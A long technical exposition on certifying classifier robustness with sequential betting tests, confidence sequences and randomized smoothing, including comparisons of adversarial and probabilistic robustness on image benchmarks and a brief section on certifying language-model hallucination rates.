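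An *e-value* is a non-negative quantity whose average is at most 1 under the tested hypothesis. In *Bayes, E-values, and Testing*, Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026) define an *e-process* as a sequence that starts with an average of at most 1 and whose expected next value, given the past, never exceeds its present value. The tester's wealth is an e-process when p is at least κ. A likelihood ratio is also an e-process when its denominator is the likelihood under the tested hypothesis, and this connects betting to Wald's test.

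With κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, the largest bet multiplies the wealth by 1/0.99 for each unchanged copy, so the wealth reaches 20 after 299 copies if none change. A single planned batch has the same minimum, but with this bet a single change reduces the wealth to zero permanently. Half that bet multiplies the wealth by 0.995/0.99 for each unchanged copy and halves it for each change. Reaching 20 then takes 595 copies if none change, but the wealth can recover after a change.

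Wald's test with a zone from 0.005 to 0.01 also gave the number 595, because half the largest bet is equivalent to that test with its certifying boundary at 20. The bet's multipliers, 0.995/0.99 and 0.005/0.01, are the likelihood ratios of those two values. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) proves that for any pair of values, one fixed bet reproduces Wald's likelihood ratio exactly.

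### How much to bet

Any permitted bet keeps the error rate within α, but a badly chosen one may never produce a certificate. The largest bet maximises the expected wealth when p is below κ, but it loses all the wealth as soon as one copy changes class. Voráček recommends the Kelly criterion, which maximises the expected *logarithm* of the wealth. Under this rule, a tester who knew p would bet according to the likelihood ratio of p to κ.

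Log-wealth must reach ln 20, or about 3, for a certificate, so the average gain per copy shows how long that takes. At p = 0.002, betting half the maximum gains 0.00364 per copy and takes about 820 copies on average, while the Kelly bet gains 0.00481 and takes about 620. Betting half the maximum loses log-wealth on average when p is above 0.0072, so an input at p = 0.008 meets the limit but may never get a certificate, even with unlimited sampling.

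One remedy is to split the money between several bets and add up the winnings. Polson and colleagues prove that such mixtures are still e-processes. Little is lost by splitting, because if a bet gets a share w of the starting money, the total is always at least w times what that bet would have earned alone.

Another remedy is to learn the right bet along the way. After k changes in n copies, Voráček estimates p as (k + ½)/(n + 1) and bets as if this were the true value. The extra half keeps the estimate away from 0 and 1, since either extreme would mean staking everything. The next table gives the number of copies needed for a certificate at κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05:

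| Betting strategy | No changes | One change | Two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest bet | 299 | never | never |
| Half the largest bet | 595 | 734 | 872 |
| Money split equally between those two | 352 | 871 | 1,010 |
| Voráček's adaptive bet | 680 | 998 | 1,242 |

The adaptive bet looks inefficient here because it starts from an estimate of 0.5, which is far too high for a stable input, and it loses about half its wealth on the first unchanged copy. But it eventually settles near the right bet for any p, and it also works for refutation. With a total error rate of 5% across both sides, it avoids the dead zone of the half-sized bet.

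### A second wager for refutation

To refute an input, the tester needs a separate wager that gains when the class changes. Each copy multiplies the wager's wealth by 1 − λκ if the class is unchanged and by 1 + λ(1 − κ) if it changes, with λ between 0 and 1/κ. If p ≤ κ, this wealth cannot grow on average, so the tester can refute the input once the wealth reaches 1/α.

Suppose κ = 0.01 and the tester chooses the bet that would be best at p = 0.05. Each change multiplies the wealth by 5, and each unchanged copy multiplies it by 0.95/0.99 ≈ 0.96. The test refutes the input if two changes occur within the first seven copies, or three within the first 47. The unadjusted right-tail test, repeated after every copy, refutes it after only one change in the first five.

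The two wagers run at the same time on the same copies, each with its own starting money and its own α. At p = κ neither wager gains money on average, so the input remains undecided with probability at least 90% however long sampling lasts. Unadjusted tests repeated indefinitely would always reach a decision eventually.

### What happens when the copies are not independent

Ville's inequality allows dependent draws but requires a condition on each draw given the past. For a certificate, the tested hypothesis is that every new copy has at least a κ chance of changing class, *whatever the earlier copies showed*. Bhardwaj and colleagues show why this condition matters with a stream in which a single coin toss determines every result. Each result on its own is a success with probability one half, but if the first is a success, so are all the others. A test against a success rate of one half issues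 a certificate after eight successes, which happens half the time instead of 5% of the time.

A sampler that moves through the neighbourhood in small steps could fail in the same way. If it starts in a large region where the class never changes, it may stay there for thousands of copies, and the wealth will grow even if p is well above κ. Independent draws from the whole neighbourhood avoid this.

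Bhardwaj and colleagues use betting to certify pipelines of language-model agents. Each trial is a whole task that the pipeline either completes correctly or fails. To check their software, they simulated 8,000 streams of 500 tasks with a success rate of exactly 0.8, the highest rate at which a certificate would still be false. They tried six bet sizes at α = 0.05, and the highest false-certificate rate was 4.71%.

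The simulation is good evidence about the error rate, but it doesn't show how quickly a reliable system gets its certificate. They conclude that a poor choice of bet can make detection 28 times slower, because the mean time to a certificate ranged from 14.6 tasks to 403.9. But those times come from the same simulated streams, so they are times to *false* certificates. The largest bet looks fastest only because it either reaches a certificate early or loses nearly all its wealth. If the true success rate were 0.9, that bet would multiply the wealth by 1.2475 after each success and by 0.01 after each failure, and would usually lose nearly all of it.

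The software never revokes a certificate once it is issued. In one check, a process reached the threshold at task 14, then failed 340 times in a row, and kept its certificate. This is consistent with Ville's inequality, which limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate, but a person who saw those failures would still be foolish to rely on it.

### From a test to a confidence sequence

A betting test gives a result for only one κ. To find which values of p remain plausible, the program conceptually runs a separate game for every candidate value between 0 and 1, with odds that are fair if p equals that value. It discards a candidate when the wealth in that game reaches 1/α. The game for the true p is fair, so the probability that the program ever discards p is at most α. The values that remain after each copy form a *confidence sequence*, a series of intervals that all contain p simultaneously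 with probability at least 1 − α.

Running infinitely many games sounds impractical, but Voráček shows that one is enough. His bets depend only on the results so far, not on the candidate value, so all the games share the same bets and differ only in their odds. After k changes in n copies, the log-wealth in the game for candidate p is

ln W(p) = ln Q − k ln p − (n − k) ln(1 − p),

where Q is the probability that the successive estimates gave to the observed results. As a function of p, this is lowest at k/n and rises on both sides, so the surviving candidates form an interval and a simple search finds its two ends. The wealth does not depend on the order of the results. A tester can therefore work out the deciding count for every sample size in advance and publish the list before drawing anything.

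For 10 changes in 2,000 copies and α = 0.05, the confidence sequence gives an interval of 0.0011 to 0.0134, about 1.8 times as wide as the fixed-sample, two-sided Clopper–Pearson interval of 0.0024 to 0.0092. At κ = 0.01, a tester who had planned exactly 2,000 copies could certify the input, but one who had kept the option of stopping at any time would have to continue sampling.

As the number of samples n grows, the width of the betting sequence is at most proportional to √((ln(1/α) + ln n)/n). The doubling schedule replaces ln n with ln ln n, so its width is eventually smaller, but the difference is small at practical sample sizes.

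### Voráček's benchmark

Voráček compared three methods for deciding whether an unknown proportion lies above or below a known threshold, with as few samples as possible and an error rate of at most α. The methods were his betting sequence, his union-bound sequence with 10% growth between looks, and the staged procedure of Horváth and colleagues.

In a simulation with a threshold of 0.91 for the majority class (κ = 0.09) and α = 0.001, he ran 1,000 trials at each of 51 true proportions. He also included Wald's test, supplied with the true proportion. A real tester wouldn't know that proportion, but this version shows the best possible average.

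He then ran the three practical methods on a network trained on CIFAR-10, under Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1. The task was to certify the smoothed classifier against perturbations of size 0.5, 1.25 or 2, which correspond to κ of about 0.31, 0.11 and 0.023. The average numbers of copies per image were:

| Method | Size 0.5 | Size 1.25 | Size 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged batches (Horváth and colleagues) | 1,976 | 3,593 | 4,623 |
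| Union-bound sequence | 635 | 2,557 | 2,670 |
| Betting sequence | 531 | 2,169 | 2,130 |

The staged procedure used between 1.7 and 3.7 times as many copies as betting. When he repeated the experiment with a retrained network, the ratio fell to between 1.2 and 1.9, and the union-bound sequence used fewer copies than betting at size 2. The averages depend heavily on a few images near the threshold, which probably explains why they vary so much between networks. The staged procedure's ranking is more stable. It used the most copies in all six comparisons, and in another six with a different kind of noise.

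Running time did not always fall as much as the number of copies. At size 0.5, the average time fell from 0.13 to 0.05 seconds per image, but in one of the other experiments betting used 15% fewer copies and took slightly longer. A graphics card works best on large batches, which suits the staged procedure. To use the card fully, Voráček filled each batch of 100 with copies of several images, giving priority to undecided images with the fewest copies so far.

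In a separate experiment, he continued sampling until the confidence interval reached a target width. For a width of 0.01, the staged procedure drew 768,560 copies per image, betting drew 199,771 and the union-bound sequence drew 197,628. For 0.02, the figures were 94,900, 47,215 and 49,198. The union-bound sequence drew the fewest copies only at the narrowest width, which fits its better long-run rate.

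### An adaptive version of Hoeffding's inequality

*PRoA* also lets sampling stop at any time, but it uses a confidence radius instead of a bet. After n copies, the radius is

r(n) = √( [0.6 ln(log₁.₁ n + 1) + ln(24/α)/1.8] / n ).

With probability at least 1 − α, the observed proportion of failures is within r(n) of the true proportion when sampling stops, whatever the stopping rule. The slowly growing first term accounts for the unlimited number of checks. The program certifies the input if the observed proportion plus r(n) is at most κ, rejects it if the observed proportion minus r(n) is above κ, and otherwise draws another batch. If it reaches the cap on samples first, it stops without a verdict.

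*PRoA* counts a failure whenever any class probability moves by at least half the gap between the two highest class probabilities on the clean image, even if the predicted class stays the same. Suppose the clean image gets 0.8 for cat and 0.1 for dog, so half the gap is 0.35. A copy with 0.4 for cat and less for every other class is still classified as a cat, but its cat probability has moved by 0.4, so it counts as a failure. The certificates are sound because every change of class involves a movement at least this large. However, a rejection doesn't prove that the class changes too often.

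The radius is wide for small thresholds because it isn't adjusted for the lower variance of small proportions. At κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, even a perfect result requires about 63,000 copies, compared with 299 for the largest bet. *PRoA* used a looser threshold of 0.05 and much smaller values of α, down to 10⁻³⁰. At that threshold and α = 10⁻¹⁰, the minimum is about 6,900 copies, compared with 449 for the largest bet.

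In one experiment, the program tested 500 CIFAR-10 images under changes of brightness and contrast, with α = 10⁻¹⁰ and a cap of 10,000 copies. It certified 434 images, rejected 52, and reached the cap undecided on the other 14. At the cap the radius is still 0.042, so the program certifies an image only if the observed failure rate is below about 0.8% and rejects it only if the rate is above 9.2%. Because this undecided range is wide, the small number of undecided images suggests that most images were either very stable or very fragile.

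The same experiment included SRC, an earlier sampling method. SRC and *PRoA* gave opposite results on 68 of the 500 images. SRC certified 32 that *PRoA* rejected, and *PRoA* certified 36 that SRC rejected. Chance can't explain this at such a low α. The stricter definition of failure could explain the 32 but not the 36, so the two programs were probably testing different properties.

On ImageNet, the average number of copies per image depended on the network and the perturbation:

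| Network | Rotation | Brightness and contrast | Blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNetV2-50 | 5,820 | 7,930 | 2,420 |
| MobileNetV2 | 7,860 | 6,650 | 3,180 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 4,970 | 9,370 | 3,790 |
| Vision Transformer | 7,260 | 9,950 | 5,020 |

Blurred images needed the fewest copies because they failed most often. The program certified only 6% to 30% of them, and it rejects an image quickly when most of its copies fail.

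*PRoA* used the Agresti–Coull interval only as a baseline in its experiments, but Mu and Lim mistook it for the paper's own method. The paper's adaptive method certified more images than the baseline in 25 of 28 combinations of network and perturbation on ImageNet. This does not show that the adaptive method's radius is tighter, because it could keep sampling while the baseline had a fixed number of copies.

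### Certifying a hallucination rate

The same three verdicts can apply to a language model's answers. In *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Mohandas (2026) repeatedly samples answers to one question and has an automatic checker mark each as valid or invalid. The rate of invalid answers takes the place of the minority proportion. Invalid answers include *hallucinations*, fluent statements that are false. If the test certifies that the rate is below the limit, the system returns the next answer the model generates. It abstains if the test rejects the question or reaches the cap.

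He tested this on LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, with a limit of 0.4, α = 0.05 and at most 40 answers per question. The test certified all the easy questions and half of the medium ones. It rejected the other half and all the hard questions, some of which were about future events. The reported averages were 9.3 answers for easy questions, 14.7 for medium ones and 6.1 for hard ones.

Two of these averages are impossible under the published rule, which adds a Hoeffding-type radius to the observed rate. With that radius, certifying takes at least 17 answers even if all are valid, and rejecting takes at least seven even if all are invalid. Either the experiment used a different rule or the averages are wrong, so the results are weak evidence for the method's speed. Betting could be that fast, since at a limit of 0.4 the largest bet certifies after six valid answers in a row.

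Abstaining gives a much weaker guarantee than the zero rate of invalid answers that Mohandas says it achieves "by construction". A certified question may have an invalid-answer rate of up to 40%, and the user receives a new sample that was not used in the test.

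## What a small minority proportion leaves open to an attacker

Regardless of the stopping rule, a certificate bounds only the probability that one random draw from the neighbourhood changes the class. An attacker can search the neighbourhood and needs only one neighbour that changes it. A CIFAR-10 image has roughly 10³⁷⁸⁰ neighbours, so a valid certificate at κ = 0.01 under uniform sampling allows up to about 10³⁷⁷⁸ of them to change the class.

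Drawing more copies hardly helps. If a million copies all keep their class, the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is 0.000003, which still allows more than 10³⁷⁷⁴ bad neighbours. Ruling out even one bad neighbour by random sampling would take about three times as many draws as there are neighbours, so checking each neighbour once would be quicker. If pixel values are continuous, even p = 0 does not rule out an adversarial point, because a single point has probability zero.

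Wang and colleagues mention unsophisticated attackers who try random noise instead of searching. A certificate limits their chance of success on each attempt, but they can try again. At p = 0.01, an attacker who sees the result of each attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 tries and 95% within 299.

### Why a search succeeds where sampling fails

A linear classifier with two classes shows how much larger an attacker's effect can be than that of random noise. The classifier multiplies each of the image's d colour values by a weight, adds the results, and chooses the class according to whether the total is above a cut-off. Suppose all the weights have the same size w and each colour value may move by up to ε. An attacker can lower the total by dεw by moving every value in whichever direction reduces it. Random changes mostly cancel each other out, so under uniform noise the standard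 deviation of the change in the total is only εw√(d/3).

The attacker's change is √(3d) times the standard deviation of the random change, or 96 times for the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. If an image's total is ten standard deviations above the cut-off, a random copy crosses it with probability below e⁻⁵⁰, or about 2 in 10²². The test would correctly certify this image at any practical κ, and no failure would appear in any feasible number of draws. Yet an attacker can change the image's class by moving each value about 10% of the allowed distance.

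Neural networks aren't linear, but an attacker can find a damaging direction in a similar way. *Projected gradient descent*, or PGD, calculates how the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) responds to each colour value. It shifts every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value outside the allowed range back inside it, and repeats. The plain PGD attacks in Zhang and colleagues' PRBench take 10 or 20 steps, far fewer than the number of copies in a typical certificate.

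### Two kinds of robustness on CIFAR-10

Mu and Lim's 2024 table compares seven ways of training a CIFAR-10 classifier. All the figures are percentages of test images:

| Training | Correct on clean image | PGD attack fails | Few misclassified neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38 | 1.25 | 84.20 |
| Ordinary, with random perturbations added | 94.21 | 1.08 | 84.15 |
| Adversarial, one-step attack (FGSM) | 84.96 | 43.50 | 83.50 |
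| Adversarial, PGD | 84.38 | 47.07 | 82.90 |
| Adversarial, TRADES | 80.42 | 48.54 | 79.12 |
| Adversarial, MART | 81.54 | 48.90 | 80.21 |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 93.82 | 0.71 | 90.63 |

*Adversarial training* attacks the network during training and teaches it to classify the attacked images correctly. TRADES and MART are variants. Probabilistically robust learning, from Robey and colleagues, draws random perturbations and trains on the ones with the highest loss.

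"Few" probably means at most 5%, because Robey and colleagues published the same figures for that tolerance, although the caption gives 1 in 10,000. The columns differ greatly under either reading. With ordinary training, 84.20% of images had few misclassified neighbours and the attack failed on only 1.25%, so at least 82.95% had few misclassified neighbours but were still successfully attacked. That share is at least 89.92% for probabilistically robust learning and at least 35.83% for PGD training.

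The last two columns rank the methods in nearly opposite orders, partly because the methods differ in clean accuracy. An image that the network misclassifies before any perturbation almost always counts as a failure in both columns. Among correctly classified images, the share with few misclassified neighbours is roughly 89% for ordinary training, 97% for probabilistically robust learning and 98% for PGD training. PGD training therefore gives the most stable predictions by either standard, but fewer of its predictions on clean images are correct.

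### What random draws actually test

In high dimensions, nearly all perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball are close to the largest allowed size. Scaling a d-dimensional ball or box by a factor s multiplies its volume by sᵈ. For d = 3,072, a ball with a radius 0.1% smaller has 0.999³⁰⁷², or 4.6%, of the volume. More than 95% of the draws land in the outermost thousandth of the radius, and the inner ball of half the radius receives about one draw in 10⁹²⁵.

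Real networks are unlikely to misclassify a whole inner ball while classifying the shell around it correctly, but uniform sampling would never reveal it if they did. A certificate for one radius therefore doesn't imply a certificate for a smaller one. Gaussian noise behaves similarly because its draws concentrate in a thin shell whose radius is about √d times the standard deviation of each value.

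A random draw from the ball travels nearly the full radius, but when d = 3,072 it typically moves only about 1/55 of the radius along any direction chosen in advance. If the boundary between two classes is flat, p is the share of the ball beyond it, and p equals 1% when the boundary is about 4.2% of the radius from the image. An attacker who knows the direction can then reach the boundary by moving about one twenty-fourth of the permitted distance.

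The same geometry allows probabilistic robustness with little loss of accuracy. Robey and colleagues analyse a linear classifier on two classes that form round Gaussian clouds, with perturbations drawn uniformly from a ball. For any fixed tolerance above zero, the lowest achievable error approaches the ordinary minimum as the number of dimensions d grows, with a gap of order 1/√d. At a tolerance of exactly zero, the gap remains. They present this as an advantage over adversarial training, and it is one for accuracy, but the loss vanishes because the requirement becomes weak. The boundary has to stay only a tiny fraction of the ball's radius away from most of the data.

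Random sampling leaves an attacker much less room with rotations. Rotating an image by up to 10 degrees in either direction varies only one number, the angle. If the angle is sampled uniformly, p ≤ 0.01 means that the angles that change the class span at most 0.2 degrees in total. A tester could check the whole range in steps of a hundredth of a degree with 2,001 runs of the classifier, and could miss only bands narrower than that. But the result would cover only rotations, not attacks that also alter individual pixels.

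To see how much depends on the distribution, Wang and colleagues trained a program to find one under which the classifier fails often. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 16 steps out of 255, they report the average share of correctly classified images that kept their class:

| Source of perturbations | Class stays correct |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | 97.21% |
| Gaussian noise | 95.28% |
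| Salt-and-pepper noise | 83.63% |
| Learned distribution | 76.29% |
| AutoAttack | 0.00% |

AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks. The learned figure of 76.29%, which they describe as conservative, is not the lowest that a distribution can produce. It comes from a distribution that may depend on both the image and its label. Such a distribution could ignore the image and depend only on the label, so the minimum over these distributions can't be higher than the minimum over label-only ones. Their label-only search reached 64.88%, so the more flexible search evidently missed worse distributions, just as a failed attack can miss an adversarial example.

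### The case for the weaker property

Many systems do face random faults. Wang and colleagues accept worst-case robustness as the right measure for security but consider it too pessimistic for sensor noise, changes in lighting and transmission errors. Zhao also presents probabilistic robustness as the more practical perspective. Robey and colleagues argue that rare perturbations cause a disproportionate share of the drawbacks of adversarial training, because this training treats every perturbation as equally important, however improbable.

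Engineers also routinely accept failure rates above zero. Zhang and Sun give the example of aviation, where certification requires the probability of a safety violation to stay below a non-zero threshold. Mu and Lim propose taking κ from IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems that ties safety levels to tolerated failure rates. A κ taken from the standard would be better justified than a round number.

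The accuracy figures also support the defence. In the 2024 table, probabilistically robust learning lost 0.56 points of clean accuracy compared with ordinary training, while PGD training lost 10. Zhang and Sun estimate the highest accuracy any classifier could achieve when some images are inherently ambiguous. For their image collections, the limit for probabilistic robustness was close to the limit for ordinary accuracy and more than 27 points above the limit for worst-case robustness.

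An attacker undermines the first two arguments because they depend on how often bad perturbations occur in operation. For rain on a camera lens, the minority proportion can estimate that frequency if the sampling distribution resembles real rain. But an attacker chooses the perturbation, so its frequency among random draws no longer matters. An image with p = 10⁻²² may fail every time an attacker perturbs it, which would violate a standard that tolerates one failure in 10,000.

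The property is therefore a reasonable target where nobody gains from an error or can control the input finely enough to cause one. A factory camera that checks bottles probably qualifies, but a spam filter doesn't because its adversaries write the inputs. Many systems are in between, and for those a certificate covers random faults, while deliberate ones need a separate test.

### Training for one kind and getting the other

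A classifier that withstands every allowed perturbation also withstands random ones from the same set, so one might expect adversarial training to improve both kinds of robustness. In *Adversarial Training for Probabilistic Robustness*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to adapt adversarial training to lower the proportion of bad neighbours. Their method, AT-PR, runs PGD from several starting points, explores the area around each adversarial example it finds, and trains on the one with the largest surrounding region in which every neighbour is adversarial. Removing a wide region should lower p more than removing an isolated point. They report that, in experiments with 38 models, AT-PR improved probabilistic robustness more than ordinary adversarial training did.

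The larger PRBench comparison, by Zhang and colleagues, includes AT-PR and finds a much smaller advantage. These are its results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1 (about 8 steps out of 255). The last column multiplies the clean accuracy by the column before it:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Withstands AutoAttack | p ≤ 0.01, correctly classified images | p ≤ 0.01, all images |
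|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 0.0% | 89.82% | 85.2% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 0.0% | 94.90% | 89.4% |
| Probabilistically robust learning | 89.91% | 0.0% | 92.56% | 83.2% |
| AT-PR | 86.35% | 44.01% | 98.24% | 84.8% |
| Adversarial, PGD | 83.83% | 46.34% | 98.01% | 82.2% |
| Adversarial, KL-PGD | 87.55% | 44.77% | 98.14% | 85.9% |

The benchmark introduces KL-PGD, a variant that uses a different loss to generate the attacks. AT-PR beats it by only 0.1 points on correctly classified images and takes 160 seconds per pass through the training data, while KL-PGD takes 27. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free" and suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods to improve it. Training on random noise has no comparable side benefit, since AutoAttack succeeded on every image against models trained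 that way.

The "for free" claim holds only if misclassified images are left out. Over all images, simple training with uniform noise does best at this radius, and ordinary training beats both PGD and AT-PR. Adversarial training does best when the noise is stronger than it was in training. At a radius of 0.1, KL-PGD classifies about 85% of random copies correctly over all images, compared with 78% for noise training and 58% for ordinary training. These figures do not count images that the network gets wrong when clean but right under noise. A user thus has little reason to use adversarial training if they expect only mild random noise, but more reason if they are unsure how strong the noise will be.

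Adversarial training also makes the result less sensitive to the kind of noise. At radius 0.1, the PGD-trained network kept the correct class on 96.59% of copies with uniform noise and 94.5% with Gaussian noise. For the network trained on uniform noise, the same change in noise reduced the proportion from 82.32% to 67.4%.

Probabilistically robust learning did worse in the benchmark than in the 2022 results. It lost about 5 points of clean accuracy instead of 0.56, and took 61 seconds per pass, twice as long as PGD training, although Robey and colleagues had described it as needing considerably less computation. The benchmark also shows the danger of relying on one attack. A 20-step PGD attack failed on 33.45% of images, but the Carlini-Wagner attack, which uses a different objective, succeeded on all of them.

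Even adversarially trained models withstand random perturbations far better than deliberate ones. In Wang and colleagues' tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 kept the correct class under uniform noise 99.84% of the time, but withstood AutoAttack on only 51.53% of the images it had classified correctly. A random-noise score close to 100% is therefore not enough to tell which images an attacker can cause the model to misclassify.

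### When a small proportion does exclude nearby attacks

Zhang and Sun identify a kind of classifier for which a small minority proportion does rule out adversarial examples, at least very close to the input. At every point, this classifier returns the class that it assigns to the largest share of that point's neighbourhood.

The paper's first theorem states that a classifier with optimal probabilistic robustness always returns the most common class in the neighbourhood of an input. If the classifier's answers everywhere else are fixed and it returns any other class at that input, that class covers at most half of the neighbourhood. Since κ is below one half, this is less than the required share of 1 − κ, and the input fails. Switching to the most common class therefore can't reduce robustness.

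The proof falls slightly short of the theorem. Where no class reaches 1 − κ, every answer fails equally, so an optimal classifier need not vote there. Changing the answers at many inputs at once would also change the shares, which the proof treats as fixed. It is therefore safer to treat voting as a condition than to infer it from optimality.

The second theorem uses the overlap between the neighbourhoods of nearby inputs. Suppose κ = 0.1 and a voting classifier gives class c to at least 90% of the neighbourhood of x. The vote at a nearby point x′ can go to another class only if c's share there is 50% or less, so moving from x to x′ must replace at least 40% of the neighbourhood. If x′ is too close to x for that, the vote at x′ also goes to c, and an attacker cannot find an adversarial example there.

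For a box in which each of d values can move by up to ε, the overlap shrinks fastest when every value shifts at once. Two boxes whose centres differ by s in every value share a fraction (1 − s/(2ε))ᵈ of their volume. Setting this equal to ½ + κ and solving for s shows that x has no adversarial examples within

s = 2ε(1 − (½ + κ)^(1/d)).

Zhang and Sun give a larger distance, ε(1 − (2κ)^(1/d)), but their proof also assumes that the nearest adversarial example is halfway between x and another input that passes with a different class. In two dimensions with κ = 0.1, the smaller distance is 0.45ε and theirs is 0.55ε, so either would be useful.

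For images, both distances are tiny. With d = 3,072, κ = 0.1 and ε equal to 8 colour steps, the protected distance is 0.0027 of a step by the first formula and 0.0042 by the second. Ordinary image files store colours in whole steps, so the protected neighbourhood contains no image other than x itself. Even the strictest threshold, κ = 0, raises the first figure only to 0.0036. The distances are so small because a minute shift in all 3,072 values is enough to replace much of the box.

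The theorem also requires the neighbourhood to have the same shape around every input, with a density that is symmetric and never increases with distance from the centre. The true minority proportion at x must be at most κ, which a certificate establishes only up to its error rate α.

An arbitrary network doesn't meet the main condition. It computes its prediction at x′ from its weights, regardless of its predictions at the points around x′, so it can return a different class at an isolated point very close to x. This is why nearly every attack could succeed against the ordinary network in the CIFAR-10 table even though it misclassified few neighbours of most images.

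However, the overlap argument doesn't rely on optimality, so it also applies when a program takes a vote over the predictions of any fixed network. If the most common class makes up at least 1 − κ of the network's predictions around x, the vote returns that class everywhere within the protected distance. This guarantee doesn't extend to the network's single prediction. It also assumes that the exact shares are known, but a program has to estimate them by sampling.

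Zhang and Sun tested voting with 100 draws per input, using three training methods on each of four datasets. Voting increased the share of inputs that met κ = 0.1 in all twelve cases, by between 0.1 and 5.3 points. With much smaller samples, voting sometimes lowered that share. They didn't attack the voting classifiers, so the experiment supports voting as a way to lower p but doesn't test the protected distance. With Gaussian noise in place of the box, the overlap depends on the straight-line distance between two inputs and not on the number of dimensions, so a vote can protect a useful distance even for images.

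## Certifying a majority vote against every small perturbation

A system that outputs a vote under Gaussian noise can have a guarantee against attackers, and the evidence for it is the same kind of count as before. The vote defines a new classifier, the *smoothed classifier* g, built from the original or *base* classifier h:

g(x) = the class c for which P(h(x + ε) = c) is largest.

Here ε is normally distributed noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, added independently to every colour value. The reference class is now the most common class in the neighbourhood, so p is the share of noisy copies classified as anything else.

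Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved how far an attacker must move the input before the vote can change. If p is below one half, g returns the same class at every input whose distance from x is less than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(1 − p),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. "Distance" means the square root of the sum of the squared changes. With colour values on a scale from 0 to 1, a distance of 1 is enough to change one value by 255 steps, 100 values by about 25 steps each, or 1,000 values by about 8.

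For p = 0.01 and σ = 0.5, the radius R is 1.16. Earlier proofs, including the one used for PixelDP, gave smaller radii for the same p.

### Why a nearby input gets the same vote

Suppose an attacker moves x by δ, a change of length r. The noisy copies now scatter around x + δ instead of x. We don't know the region of image space where h returns c, only that it has probability 1 − p under the original noise. To cover the worst case, we therefore find the region with that probability under the original noise that has the lowest probability under the shifted noise.

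We can find the worst region for c by ranking all points by how much likelier they are under the shifted noise than under the original. This ratio rises in the direction of δ and does not change in directions perpendicular to δ. By the reasoning of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the worst region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which are all the points on the near side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

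The rest is a calculation in one dimension. Along δ, the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so the near side has probability 1 − p if the boundary is σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) away from x. Moving the centre of the noise a distance r towards the boundary leaves c with a share of

Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − p) − r/σ).

This is above one half exactly when r is less than σΦ⁻¹(1 − p), which is the stated radius. With p = 0.01, the radius is 2.33σ. An attack of length σ leaves c with at least 91% of the vote, and one of length 2σ leaves it with at least 63%.

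The number of dimensions drops out, unlike with the uniform box, because only the direction of δ matters. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.5, the noise has a typical length of about 28, while the certified distances are around 1 or 2, so the base classifier receives the attacker's change only with much larger random changes added to it.

The proof assumes nothing about h. If h is a linear classifier with two classes, it has the flat boundary, and an attack just larger than R can change the vote. For a neural network, the vote may stay the same well beyond R, but Cohen and colleagues show that a bound on p alone cannot prove a larger radius.

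### The radius as a threshold on p

A user who wants a guarantee up to distance r needs σΦ⁻¹(1 − p) to be at least r. Rearranging gives p ≤ κ, with

κ = 1 − Φ(r/σ).

Certifying the vote out to r is therefore the left-tail test at this κ, applied to copies with Gaussian noise. The table also gives the smallest batch that can certify each radius at α = 0.001, which requires every copy to receive the same class:

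| Radius r | Threshold κ | Fewest copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5σ | 0.309 | 19 |
| σ | 0.159 | 40 |
| 2σ | 0.023 | 301 |
| 3σ | 0.00135 | 5,114 |
| 4σ | 0.00003 | about 218,000 |

In the earlier example with κ = 0.01 and α = 0.05, 299 unchanged copies were enough for a certificate. If the noise is Gaussian and the system outputs the vote, they also rule out every attack shorter than 2.33σ. The guarantee still doesn't cover a single prediction by h.

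Refutation is a weaker result here than for probabilistic robustness. If the right-tail test rejects, we conclude that p is above κ, so this theorem can't certify the radius r. An attack of length r may still not exist, because h may be far from the worst case in the proof.

The choice of σ determines which radii can feasibly be certified. The neighbourhood used earlier for CIFAR-10, in which each of the 3,072 colour values may change by up to 8 steps, extends to a distance of 1.74. With σ = 0.5, this distance is about 3.5σ and κ is about 0.00025. With σ = 0.25, it is about 7σ, and even a unanimous vote would need about four trillion copies to certify the prediction.

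More noise also makes the copies harder to classify. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained their base classifiers on noisy images, but still found a trade-off between accuracy and certified distance. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 was right on 67% of images, and they certified the correct class out to a distance of 0.5 for 49% of images. With σ = 1, it was right on only 44%, but they certified the correct class out to a distance of 3 for 12%.

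### PREDICT returns the vote or abstains

Because a program can only estimate g(x), Cohen and colleagues give one procedure for predicting the vote and another for certifying it.

The first, PREDICT, draws n noisy copies of the input, counts the votes for each class, and tests whether the leader's margin over the runner-up could be due to chance. If the two classes were equally common, each vote for one of them would be like a fair coin toss, so PREDICT runs a two-sided binomial test on their combined votes with a success probability of one half. It returns the leader if the p-value is at most α and abstains otherwise. With α = 0.001 and 100 votes split between two classes, the leader needs at least 67 votes for PREDICT to return it.

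The test is two-sided because either class could have come out ahead by luck. PREDICT also picks the two classes from the same counts it tests, which would normally bias the result. Hung and Fithian designed the test for this situation, and Cohen and colleagues rely on their result to show that PREDICT returns a class other than g(x) with probability at most α.

Eleven unanimous votes are enough for PREDICT at α = 0.001, so it takes far less computation than certification. On ImageNet, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image with 100 copies, while certifying an image with 100,000 copies took 110 seconds.

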